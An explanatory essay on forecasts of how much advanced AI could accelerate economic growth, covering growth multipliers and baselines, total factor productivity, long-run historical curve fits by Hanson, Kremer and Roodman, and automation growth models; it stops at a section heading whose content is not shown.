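# Forecasting how much AI could speed up economic growth

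## What a growth multiplier compares

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the value of the goods and services an economy produces. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters have tried to estimate how much advanced artificial intelligence could speed it up, and they tend to express their answers as multiples of the historical pace, such as ten times faster, a century of progress in a decade, or an economy that doubles every year. Their estimates vary widely. The growth scenarios in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) include both a 7% increase in output over ten years, or 0.68% a year, and the 30% a year that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the economy could reach by the end of this decade.

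Much of that gap is disagreement about AI, but some of it comes from people measuring different things from different starting points. Simple arithmetic can resolve that part.

A growth multiplier is a forecast rate of economic growth or technological progress divided by a historical rate that the forecaster has chosen as the baseline. To know what a multiplier means, you also need to know what is growing, whether the faster pace lasts, and what AI would have to be able to do before the speedup starts.

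### Growth rates and baselines

Most of the dramatic claims are about gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) that GWP also equals world population times average income. So GWP can double because there are twice as many people or because people are twice as rich, and past growth has come from both.

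Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to the previous year's total. At a growth rate *g*, output after *n* years is (1 + *g*)^*n* times its starting level, and its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. Davidson puts average world growth since 1900 at about 3% a year. Output doubles in about 23 years at that rate, compared with 2.6 years at 30%.

Because growth compounds, you also can't infer much about the total size of the economy from a multiplier on its growth rate alone. Ten years of 3% growth would make the world economy 34% larger, while ten years of 30% growth would make it almost fourteen times as large. An economy that doubles every year is growing at 100%, which is a multiplier of about 33 on the 3% baseline.

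The 3% baseline is a choice. In its April 2026 outlook, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put average world growth for 2000–19 at 3.7%. By October, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), it expected 3.1% for 2026, after 3.5% in 2025. A forecast of 30% is ten times a 3% baseline but about eight times a 3.7% one. The choice of baseline hardly matters for a forecast that large, but it matters a good deal for a forecast of 4%.

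The usual baseline for growth in income per person in the richest countries is 2% a year. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that US growth has held at roughly that rate for 150 years. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived during that period. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, argues that all of those inventions may have been needed just to keep the economy growing at 2%. Because the baseline already includes their effects, AI would have to do more than they did to raise the growth rate. If AI is as important as electricity, it might only keep growth at 2%.

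World output grows faster than American income per person because the world's population is also growing and poorer countries are catching up, as Davidson explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). "Ten times faster" therefore means 30% a year for world output but 20% for American income per person.

### Technology, or what the inputs leave over

Other forecasts are about technology, and economists measure that with the help of a production function, a formula that turns an economy's inputs into its output. A common version, with the exponents that Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use, is

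$$Y = A \, K^{0.3} L^{0.7}$$

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings, computers), *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. Double both capital and labour, and output doubles. Double capital alone, and output rises by only 23%, since 2^0.3 is 1.23. Davidson illustrates why with a giveaway of laptops. The first billion go to the workers who gain most from them, and output rises. By the time ten billion are out there, the next billion make little difference, because the world has run short of people to use them.

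*A* multiplies whatever the inputs produce. Economists call it total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of combined labour and capital. Nobody observes TFP directly, so the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), calculates it by dividing an index of output by an index of combined labour and capital. In 2025, the output of private US businesses outside farming grew 2.6% and their combined inputs grew 1.7%. TFP grew 0.8%, not 0.9%, because the figures are rounded.

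Total factor productivity (TFP) is a remainder, so it reflects returns to scale and the movement of resources between firms as well as better technology. It also varies a lot from year to year. *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a series on FRED, the St Louis Federal Reserve's data service, shows TFP growing 3.9% in 2021 and shrinking 1.1% in 2022, though American technology did not get worse in 2022.

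Longer averages are steadier but still differ. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts TFP growth at 0.6% a year for 2007–19 and 1.0% for 2019–25, and long-run technology forecasters tend to assume 1% to 1.5%. The same forecast, that AI will raise TFP growth to 2% a year, is a speedup of 3.3 times against the 2007–19 average, 2 times against 2019–25, and 1.6 times against a long-run rate of 1.25%.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put technological progress in the developed world at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. This is roughly consistent with TFP growth of 1.25%, because they count technology as something that multiplies labour alone, while TFP multiplies labour and capital together. If people save a steady share of their income, the stock of machines grows in step with output. Output per worker then grows at a rate *g* equal to TFP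 growth plus 0.3*g*, where the last term is the contribution of the extra machines. With TFP growth of 1.25%, *g* is 1.25 / 0.7, or about 1.8%, which is close to the 2% of the long American record.

### Two readings of "a century in a decade"

The phrase has at least two meanings in the literature, and they are a long way apart.

Davidson writes that if gross world product (GWP) grew 30% a year, the world would make as much technological and economic progress in ten years as it made in the last hundred. Electrification in Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950; at ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years. Because GWP is a total, it could grow this fast even if some fields, such as fundamental physics (Davidson's example), did not speed up at all.

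In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare rates of technological progress. They ask the reader to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925, with the first moon landing in mid-1929, and they forecast a similar speed-up from AI based on how much research AI systems could do. They measure progress by total factor productivity (TFP) and take 1.25% a year as the normal pace.

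A century of TFP growth at 1.25% a year multiplies technology by about 3.5. To fit that increase into ten years, TFP has to grow about 13% a year. A century of GWP growth at 3% a year multiplies output by 19, and fitting that into ten years takes growth of about 34% a year.

| What grows | Baseline rate | Doubling time | Rise over a century | Rate that fits the century into a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
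| Technology (TFP) | 1.25% | 56 years | 3.5-fold | 13% |
| US income per person | 2% | 35 years | 7-fold | 22% |
| World output | 3% | 23 years | 19-fold | 34% |

(The last figure is 34% and not 30% because of compounding. Ten years at 30% give a fourteen-fold rise, somewhat short of a century's worth. Davidson's "ten times faster" and "100 years in ten" are near enough the same claim, but not exactly.)

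If technology grew at 13% and the stock of machines kept pace, output per worker would grow at about 19%, by the same reasoning as before. The stock probably would not keep pace for the first several years, because the machines would have to be built. Even 19% is far below 34%, so a reader could accept MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast in full and still think Davidson's scenario unlikely, at least as long as people go on doing most of the work. If machines replace the workers, the 0.3 and 0.7 in the formula no longer hold, and neither does this calculation.

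Some claims of a tenfold speedup concern a third quantity, physical output, such as factories, robots, tonnes of steel and watts of power. This output can multiply while GDP grows much more slowly, because goods become cheaper as they become abundant.

### Gains that stop

Suppose AI makes the economy 19% larger. This might reflect a higher growth rate or a level gain, which is a one-off rise in output after which growth returns to its previous rate.

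In a calculation that the Conversable Economist post takes from Jones, total output rises by an estimated 19% if AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is about half of the economy's inputs. Spread over twenty years, that adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, and over ten years about 1.7. After that, it adds nothing to growth, because AI cannot replace the same labour twice. Software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy, is a simpler case. If all of it became free tomorrow, output would rise, but there would be no further price cut the next year to raise it again.

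Level gains can be large. An economy whose growth rate rose permanently from 3% to 4% would take eighteen years to overtake one that got the 19% gain at the start and kept growing at 3%. After that, the faster-growing economy's lead would keep widening.

A very large one-time gain in the level of output can look like a lasting rise in the growth rate while it is under way. A tenfold rise in output over twenty years looks like growth of 12% a year, four times the baseline, and an economist ten years in would have a hard time telling from the growth figures alone that it would end. Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote their review at the research group Epoch AI, take this possibility seriously. In a toy model where AI cheaply automates nine tenths of all tasks and people still do the rest, they find that output can rise a hundredfold. Whether that counts as explosive growth depends on how quickly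 it happens. Leaving aside other sources of growth, a hundredfold gain averages 30% a year only if it arrives within about eighteen years, and a tenfold gain only if it arrives within about nine. They concede that it could take much longer, and they rate this argument below their others.

A growth multiplier of four might describe a permanent increase in the growth rate or a temporary one during a twenty-year transition. These would lead to world economies of very different sizes by 2100.

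### Where the 30% threshold comes from

Forecasters use the term explosive growth for GWP growth of about 30% a year or more. The threshold comes from a draft report on when "transformative AI" might arrive, by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that drives GWP growth to about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current pace, and put the chance of it by 2100 at about 80%. Davidson wanted to know whether ordinary economic forecasting, which has growth staying near 3% for the rest of the century, gave a strong reason to dismiss a probability that high. He concluded that it did not, and 30% remained the threshold.

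The threshold of 30% annual growth is a round number, ten times a baseline of 3%. An economy growing at 25% a year would fall short of it despite doubling in just over three years, so the threshold is a somewhat poor test of whether the world has changed. It does give people a common target to argue about.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a stricter definition, in which growth is explosive when GWP in some year exceeds 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. This excludes rebounds that only recover lost output. If output fell by 30% one year and rose by 40% the next, the world would still be 2% poorer than before the crash.

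### The condition

Almost every large multiplier is conditional. MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade starts only once AI can do roughly as much research as all human researchers combined, and they warn against reading it as the ten years from 2025. Jones concludes that if machines can perform every task a human can, faster growth is "distinctly possible", with some tasks slowing it down. Trammell and Korinek work out the effects of such machines but decline to say how likely they are.

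The probability of explosive growth is lower when it isn't conditional on human-level AI arriving. In 2021 Davidson gave at least a 10% probability to explosive growth by 2100. He reached this roughly by multiplying a better than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive in time by a better than one in three chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. Either "one in three" or "one in ten" fairly reports his view, as long as the reader knows that the first is conditional. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu put the probability of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century at about 50%. Their estimate is comparable to Davidson's one in ten, since both account for whether the AI arrives as well as whether explosive growth follows.

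The condition can also be hidden in a definition. Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that brings growth of 20–30% a year. Trammell and Korinek use the same term for AI that lets machines stand in for workers closely enough to drive growth without them, so they have to show that fast growth results. A sentence like "transformative AI would make the economy grow ten times faster" is therefore true by definition in Cotra's sense, but a substantial claim about economics in Trammell and Korinek's.

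The multipliers are based on long-run data on world growth, economic models of automation and of research, judgements about AI's effect on its own development, industrial data, measured productivity, and the expectations of experts and financial markets.

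## Extrapolating from the long history of world growth

The 3% baseline describes only the recent past. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, estimated GWP back to 10,000 BC for *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). By his figures, the world economy grew about 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, and 3.1% a year between 1913 and 2019. Someone in 1820 who used the previous three centuries as a baseline would have needed a growth multiplier of about ten to predict the growth rate after 1913.

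Researchers have projected this acceleration forward in two ways. Some treat history as a few long phases of steady growth, separated by jumps in the growth rate, and estimate how big the next jump would be. Others fit a single curve on which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and extend it into the future.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted a formula to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. The formula combines three exponential curves, which he calls growth modes, each with a fixed doubling time. He identified them with foraging, farming and industry. A new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of a slow economy and eventually becomes most of it. Farming populations had been growing for several millennia before farming overtook foraging in his fit, around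 4900 BC. For comparison, he added an older trend, the size of the largest animal brains.

| Mode | Doubling time | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 |

If another mode arrived and sped up growth by one of these ratios, the doubling time would fall from the industrial mode's 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. At two weeks per doubling, output would grow 67-million-fold in a year. In the December 2000 version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

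"Weakly" is fair, because there are only three ratios and one of them compares economies with brains, which leaves two jumps in economic growth in human history. The ratios also depend on the formula. Hanson's simpler version adds up four exponentials. The extra one, with a doubling time of 58 years, sits between farming and industry and has no obvious interpretation. It splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller jumps, so the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. Four years means growth of 19% a year, a multiplier of about six. Hanson prefers the three-mode version, which avoids the extra mode by letting one mode give way to the next gradually. It fits only modestly better, with a squared error 8.5% smaller, but growth as slow as 19% a year is possible only under the four-exponential version.

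He also refitted both versions using only data up to 1900. The simpler one forecast a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold rise in his data. His preferred version forecast a 22-fold rise, mostly because it dated the arrival of the industrial mode to 2060, forty years later than it did when fitted to the full data.

In the three-mode fit, industry overtakes the older economy in 2020, when the formula gives world growth of between 5% and 6% a year and rising. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year. Part of the gap comes from Hanson's data. He used the series in DeLong (1998), which "somewhat arbitrarily" added a fourfold rise in output per person since 1800 to allow for new kinds of goods. Over two centuries, that adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, too little to close the gap.

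Hanson's dates for the next growth mode are even less precise. If the industrial era multiplied output by as much as farming or foraging did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Counting the growth within each mode differently gives a date between 2067 and 2120.

### Kremer's feedback loop

Unlike Hanson's modes, the single-curve approach starts from a cause of growth. Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two claims, which Jason Collins (2013) explains plainly in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*. The first is that more people produce more ideas. The second is that, near subsistence, better technology ends up feeding more people without making them richer for long.

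Suppose the amount of land is fixed and output is *A* × *P*^α, where *A* is technology, *P* is population and α is less than 1. Income per person is then *A* / *P*^(1−α). If population always grows until income is back at subsistence, population can rise only when technology does, and it rises in step with it. If the growth rate of technology is in turn proportional to the number of people having ideas, then

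$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} = cP$$

for some constant *c*. Double the population and its growth rate doubles, so the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes a thousand years, the next takes 500, then 250, and all the infinitely many doublings after that fit within two thousand years of the start. This is hyperbolic growth.

Kremer tested the equation on population estimates going back a million years and found that the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than the long-run estimates because it does not depend on a single uncertain time series.

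The curve reaches infinity on a particular date, which is awkward for a forecast. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population estimates and predicted, with some humour, that population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. World population left that curve decades ago. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

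### Roodman's curve and its receding date

Roodman applied the loop to output and let the data determine how strong it is. Leaving aside the exact form of the noise, his equation is

$$\text{growth rate of } Y = sY^{B} + \delta + \text{noise}$$

where *Y* is GWP, *s* sets the overall speed and δ allows for slow decay. The important number is *B*. If it is 0, growth is exponential. If it is 1, growth is proportional to size, as in Kremer's model. Any value above 0 takes output to infinity at a finite date if nothing interferes. Roodman's preferred estimate, from 35 observations between 10,000 BC and 2019, is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%.

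The noise stands for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and its effects carry forward, so an early setback delays later growth. Roodman simulated thousands of possible futures starting from output in 2019. In the median simulation, output becomes infinite in 2047, and his companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), gives a 95% range of 16 years either side. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson restates this in the terms used in the debate about AI, as a 50% chance that growth reaches 30% a year by 2043.

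Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that some neglected factor would start to matter, such as the time innovations need to spread or the supply of energy. When he added depletable natural resources to a related model, output shot up and then collapsed to nearly nothing.

The problem with the curve appears well before 2047. The last column here shows the growth rates that Roodman's fitted equation gives, without the noise, for the GWP figures in his table.

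| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth rate from the equation at the start of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 1970–80 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980–90 | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2000–10 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2010–19 | 3.6% | 6.0% |

The equation gives a growth rate of about 7% for 2019, roughly double the actual rate. World output has grown ninefold since 1960 without any acceleration, but under the equation the growth rate would have more than tripled over that period.

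This greatly affects the projected date. On a curve of this type, the time left before infinity is 1 / (*B* × the current growth rate), which is about 25 years starting from the equation's 7% and about 50 starting from the growth the world actually had. Stopping the series in 2000 gives a median explosion date of 2031, and adding the next nineteen years of data makes it sixteen years later. With DeLong's output figures, also stopped in 2000, the median is 2022. Hanson, who tried a hyperbola for comparison with his modes, got 2004.

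Roodman acknowledges the misfit. He refitted the model to the data before each observation and checked where that observation fell among the simulated paths. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, and all four observations since 1990 were low. If the noise were random, the observations would not be too high for a century and then too low for decades.

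### How much the ancient numbers can bear

Almost all of these fits use the same source for the ancient world, a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer, DeLong and Roodman used it, and Hanson relied on it through DeLong. McEvedy and Jones wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a review on the website of the book *What We Owe the Future*, calls the method behind all six datasets it considers "educated guess-work".

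Roodman assumes income of $400 a person in 10,000 BC and fills in most dates before 1500 by letting income rise with population. His GWP series therefore mostly reflects estimated population until quite recently. When he fitted the same equation to income per person instead, the median path starting in 10,000 BC exploded before 6600 BC.

Roodman checked whether errors in the old figures would matter by scaling them all up or down, the oldest by a factor of nearly three. The explosion date moved only from 2047 to 2043 or 2050. But this test shifts the whole ancient record in one direction, and the evidence that growth accelerated within that record is much more fragile. In his table, world population grew about 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and 0.064% a year between AD 1 and 1500. If the AD 1 figure is raised by half, from 168 million to 252 million, the rates become 0.041% and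 0.037%, and the apparent acceleration disappears. That change is well within the uncertainty range Roodman adopts for AD 1, which is plus or minus 75%.

Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, made a broader case against the smooth curve. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book, and he concluded that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long-standing hyperbolic trend. A positive *B* is not enough to establish such a trend, because Roodman's equation would also give one for an economy that did not grow at all before 1700 and grew 2% a year ever after. When Garfinkel fitted population data from 10,000 BC onwards and added later dates one by one, *B* was not clearly above zero until about 1750. Giving longer intervals more weight made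 *B* positive earlier, but mainly because of a single interval, 10,000 to 5000 BC.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the smooth curve in the discussion under Garfinkel's essay. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but thought this only removed one data point. He argued that three separate exponentials should fit better than one accelerating curve because they have many more free parameters, yet they fit badly after 1500, when growth kept rising over several centuries and the data are more reliable. His point about simplicity is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the forecast, because the smooth curve is also wrong about the last fifty years, for which the data are most reliable.

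Hanson's modes suffer from the same poor data. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he calls the evidence on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found that early farming societies in Europe grew no faster than foraging societies in North America during the same period. If that holds generally, one of Hanson's two economic jumps, the one from foraging to farming, is doubtful, or at least came well after people began to farm.

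Replying to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman allowed that growth may accelerate in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are over. But he pointed out that modeling growth as separate jumps does not necessarily give a more cautious forecast. If Hanson's series of growth modes continued, the mode after next could arrive within days of the next one and double output in seconds, so the jumps would also converge on a date. He added that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may offer little more insight than verbal argument.

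### The slowdown and the catch-up economies

Falling birth rates are a natural explanation for the growth rate levelling off. Kremer's loop needs extra output to lead to extra people, who then have extra ideas. In the last century or so, people in most of the world have used higher incomes to live better and have had fewer children. Output still pays for research, but it no longer leads to a proportionate increase in the number of people who can do it.

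Roodman isn't satisfied with this, and he has a point. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person grew at a fairly steady 1.7% a year throughout. If population growth sets the pace of innovation, income growth should have slowed noticeably by now. He suspects that steady growth is harder to explain, and that it may be a pause of a century or two in a longer acceleration. A commenter on the web essay *Hyperbolic growth* instead suggests that growth may have already peaked, since the world economy has doubled three times since 1965 while annual growth fell from about 6% to about 3.5%.

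Some countries have grown much faster than the world average. Japan's economy grew by close to 10% a year in the 1960s, and China's did so for about three decades from around 1980. These cases are good evidence that a large economy can build factories, train workers and reorganise itself fast enough to grow at three times the 3% baseline. They are poor evidence about growth at the frontier, meaning in countries already using the best technology available, because Japan and China were adopting techniques that worked elsewhere. Japan's growth slowed as it had fewer techniques left to copy.

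Catch-up growth has also raised recent world growth, and it cannot last indefinitely. Without China, growth in the last rows of the table above would fall even further below Roodman's curve.

If AI quickly pushed the technological frontier far ahead, every country would be in something like Japan's position in 1960, with a stock of proven technology not yet in use. Ten per cent a year, a third of the threshold for explosive growth, would then be a rough guide to how fast an economy of human workers and managers can grow by adopting it. An economy in which machines did the adopting might grow faster, but East Asia's growth provides no evidence about that.

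### What history can support

In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, makes a point that nobody disputes. Growth has been much faster since the Industrial Revolution, a far shorter period than the ones before it. Davidson, whose 2021 report drew on Roodman's fit, makes a cautious argument from this that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. Growth has risen a great deal before and economists don't fully understand why, so forecasters should give some probability to its happening again.

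World growth rates have changed by a factor of ten or more in the past, and forecasts based on the preceding few centuries would have missed the change. So steady growth since 1900 doesn't rule out a large multiplier. But neither Hanson's formula nor Roodman's includes AI, and both would give the same forecast if computers had never existed. With only one or two past jumps, and a curve that has been wrong since about 1990, we can't tell from the record what would set off another change or whether it would bring growth of 6%, 30% or more.

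## Growth models in which machines replace workers

Unlike formulas fitted to the long record, growth models set out which inputs an economy uses and how it gets more of each, so in principle they can show what AI would change. Economists built the standard models to explain the steady growth of the past century. Most of them give much faster growth if you drop the assumption that production needs people. This result is the main theoretical support for large growth multipliers.

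### The input an economy cannot build

Economists call an input accumulable if reinvested output can increase it. Machines are accumulable because a country can set aside part of its output to build more of them. Human labour has not been accumulable for the last century or so, because in most of the world people stopped having more children as they got richer.

If technology and the workforce stay fixed in the earlier production function, *Y* = *A* *K*^0.3 *L*^0.7, output grows more slowly than the stock of machines, as in the laptop example, but wear and tear grows as fast as the stock. If people save a fifth of their income, all the saving eventually goes on replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops until technology improves or the workforce grows.

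Now suppose that a company can buy a machine that does everything a worker does. Then *L* is accumulable too. Doubling both kinds of machinery doubles output, which doubles saving, so the next doubling takes no longer than the last. The economy grows at a steady rate

$$g = s \, \frac{Y}{W} - \delta$$

where *W* is the value of all machinery, including the machines that do the workers' jobs, *s* is the share of output that people save, and δ is the share of machinery that wears out each year. With human workers, *Y*/*W* falls as machinery piles up. Under full automation it stays put.

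In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek places this in a longer history. Before industrialisation, land was scarce and labour was reproducible. In the industrial age, capital became reproducible and labour was the bottleneck. With advanced AI, both would be reproducible. Davidson describes the change as repairing Kremer's feedback loop, with AI systems replacing the missing people.

### An example with numbers

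Erdil and Besiroglu start from the US economy of 2019, which produced about $20 trillion of output with 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. They hold technology fixed and suppose that a $15,000 AI system does as much work as an average American worker. In their model, investors then get the most output by putting 70% of their money into AI workers and 30% into other capital. Each dollar invested this way yields about $1.50 of output a year, compared with 29 cents per dollar of capital in the actual 2019 economy.

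If $100 of machinery produces $150 in the first year and people save 20% of that, they add $30 of machinery. The next year, $130 of machinery produces $195, of which they save $39, and so on. The economy grows 30% a year, just enough to count as explosive growth, with no new inventions and a saving rate that is normal for a Western country.

The price of a machine worker matters most in this calculation because it is by far the least certain number. The same formula gives these growth rates at other prices.

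| Price of a machine worker | Output per dollar of machinery per year | Growth with 20% saving, before wear |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $1.50 | 30% |
| $37,500 | $0.80 | 16% |
| $150,000 | $0.30 | 6% |
| $900,000 | $0.09 | 1.7% |

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the $15,000 figure from the price of computing in 2023 and Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. The third row uses Carlsmith's higher estimate, which is ten times as large. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case unless chips get cheaper.

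The first row also looks too optimistic by their own figures. They assume a $30,000 chip that uses $30,000 of electricity over three years and does the work of about 1.6 brains, which comes to $37,500 per machine worker. They seem to have divided the cost by three years of a chip's computing as if it were one year's. The mistake matters less because they expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would close the gap in a little over three years.

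They also leave out robot bodies. A welding robot cost around $100,000 when they wrote, and adding that to the price of every machine worker would cut growth from 30% to about 7%. Many jobs don't need a body, and mass production would make robots cheaper, so 7% is too pessimistic. But the drop shows how much the result depends on assuming that all work is computing.

Depreciation and investment delays both lower the growth estimate. If 30% of machinery wears out each year, people have to save 40% of output to keep growth at 30%, a saving rate some East Asian countries have reached. If investment takes about three years to turn into working machines, growth falls to roughly 60% of what the simple formula gives, or 19% instead of 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu think this delay is small enough to ignore beside the other uncertainties, which is fair, but it would still put growth well below the threshold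 they are testing.

The last row is roughly the price at which a machine worker starts to pay for itself, if it lasts as long as other capital. In the formula, an average worker accounts for about $78,000 of output a year, and other capital earns about 8.6%, so investors would pay up to about $900,000 for a machine that did the same work. At that price, reinvestment would add capital more slowly than normal wear and tear used it up. Machines that can do every job could therefore be profitable long before they made the economy grow faster.

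### When machines also do the research

So far technology has stayed fixed. If it improves, each dollar of machinery produces more each year than the year before, and the growth rate itself rises. In the September 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek describe *A* in the simplest automated economy as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If *A* keeps rising, robots might double in number in the first year and triple in the second.

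Machines could also do the research. A larger economy would then pay for more research, which would improve technology and make the economy larger again. Such an economy has increasing returns, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles output. Its growth is hyperbolic, as in Kremer's model, but with machines in place of people.

Growth can accelerate without optimistic assumptions about research. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in which research effort has to grow 1% a year to keep total factor productivity (TFP) growing 0.32% a year. On that estimate, doubling research effort eventually improves technology by about 25%. Growth then accelerates as long as doubling all machinery raises output by more than 60% at a given level of technology, because the two gains together more than double output (1.25 × 1.6 = 2). With constant returns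 to scale, doubling machinery would raise output by 100%, well above that threshold.

Trammell and Korinek conclude in their review that automating production is enough to raise growth a great deal under almost any standard assumptions, and that automating both production and research usually gives hyperbolic growth. They find that automating only research has an ambiguous effect. The effect of automating production also depends on which part is automated. If machines can build machines but making consumer goods still requires people, with an exponent of 0.3 on capital, then a stock of machines growing at 30% a year raises consumption by only 9% a year.

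### Why the published rates differ

Robin Hanson built an early version of this argument in 2001. As Erdil and Besiroglu describe his paper, expensive machines at first take only the jobs where they have the biggest advantage over people, and later take most jobs. Growth rises about ninefold, from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which he assumed computers improve.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assumes that machines become able to do steadily more demanding tasks. In its business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and output grows about 2% a year indefinitely. In two other scenarios, machines reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to perform every task that people can, after 20 years or after five. Korinek and Suh took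 this range from a forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The economy then grows 18% a year in both scenarios, less than half of Hanson's rate. Wages collapse before automation is complete, after about three years in the faster case.

The 18% is simple to reproduce. In a fully automated economy, their growth rate is

$$g = \frac{A - \rho - \delta}{\eta} = \frac{0.5 - 0.04 - 0.1}{2} = 0.18$$

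where *A* is output per unit of machinery, ρ measures people's impatience, δ is wear, and η measures how strongly people prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time. None of these numbers describes AI. The saving rate follows from them too, and it is 56% of output, nearly three times what Erdil and Besiroglu assume. If people saved 20% in Korinek and Suh's economy, it would not grow at all. Each dollar of machinery would yield 50 cents, people would save 10 cents of that, and 10 cents of machinery would wear out.

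People might work less as they became richer, but under full automation this would hardly affect output, because they would be doing very little of the work anyway. Saving less would matter much more, and Trammell and Korinek think saving could rise or fall. Higher returns would reward saving but also make people feel richer, which could lead them to save less. Income would also move from wage earners to owners of capital, who currently save more. They show that if technology keeps improving and people's willingness to postpone consumption stays within fixed limits, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating in the long run, though growth could still be slow for the first couple of decades.

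Davidson's 2021 report took a range of models that economists had designed to explain steady growth, added machines that substitute very well for labour, and found that the models typically gave explosive growth. The same models predict slowing growth if AI does not become that good a substitute. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years while growth in income per person has only held steady, and there will be fewer new researchers as population growth slows. Davidson therefore also calls stagnation "highly plausible" this century. The 3% baseline could be too high for the second half of the century, in which case any given growth rate would be a larger multiple of growth without AI.

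### Is the result a knife-edge?

A common complaint about these models is that, with technology fixed, they produce steady growth only if the exponent on everything machines can supply is exactly 1. If it is slightly lower, growth eventually stops, and if it is slightly higher, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Nobody can measure an economy's returns to scale precisely enough to tell which case applies, and some inputs, such as land and minerals, are in fixed supply, which pushes the exponent below 1.

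The complaint is right about the distant future but much weaker for the next few decades. Lowering the exponent in the $15,000 example from 1 to 0.95 leaves 5% of income to land and other natural resources, about the most they receive today. After growing a hundredfold, the stock of machinery is still growing at 24% a year instead of 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu make a related point with physical quantities. People have built on only about 1.5% of the world's habitable land and use about a thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth from the sun, so there is room for a hundredfold expansion, which takes about 18 years at 30% a year.

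Trammell and Korinek show that when a fixed share of income goes to natural resources, long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by that share. With TFP growth of 1.25% a year and a 5% share, the economy grows 25% a year. The result is quite sensitive to that share, since growth falls to 12.5% with a 10% share and to about 6% with a 20% share. Korinek and Suh assumed a 10% share and no technological progress, and found that the economy eventually stagnates.

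Resources' share of income might also not stay fixed. If resources are hard to replace, their share grows as everything else becomes abundant, and output growth slows to the pace at which people or machines learn to use resources better. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely to limit growth soon, because the share is small and isn't rising. That evidence is reassuring about an economy growing at 3% but less informative about one growing at 25%, because estimates find energy much harder to replace over short periods than over long ones.

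### Nine reasons it might not happen

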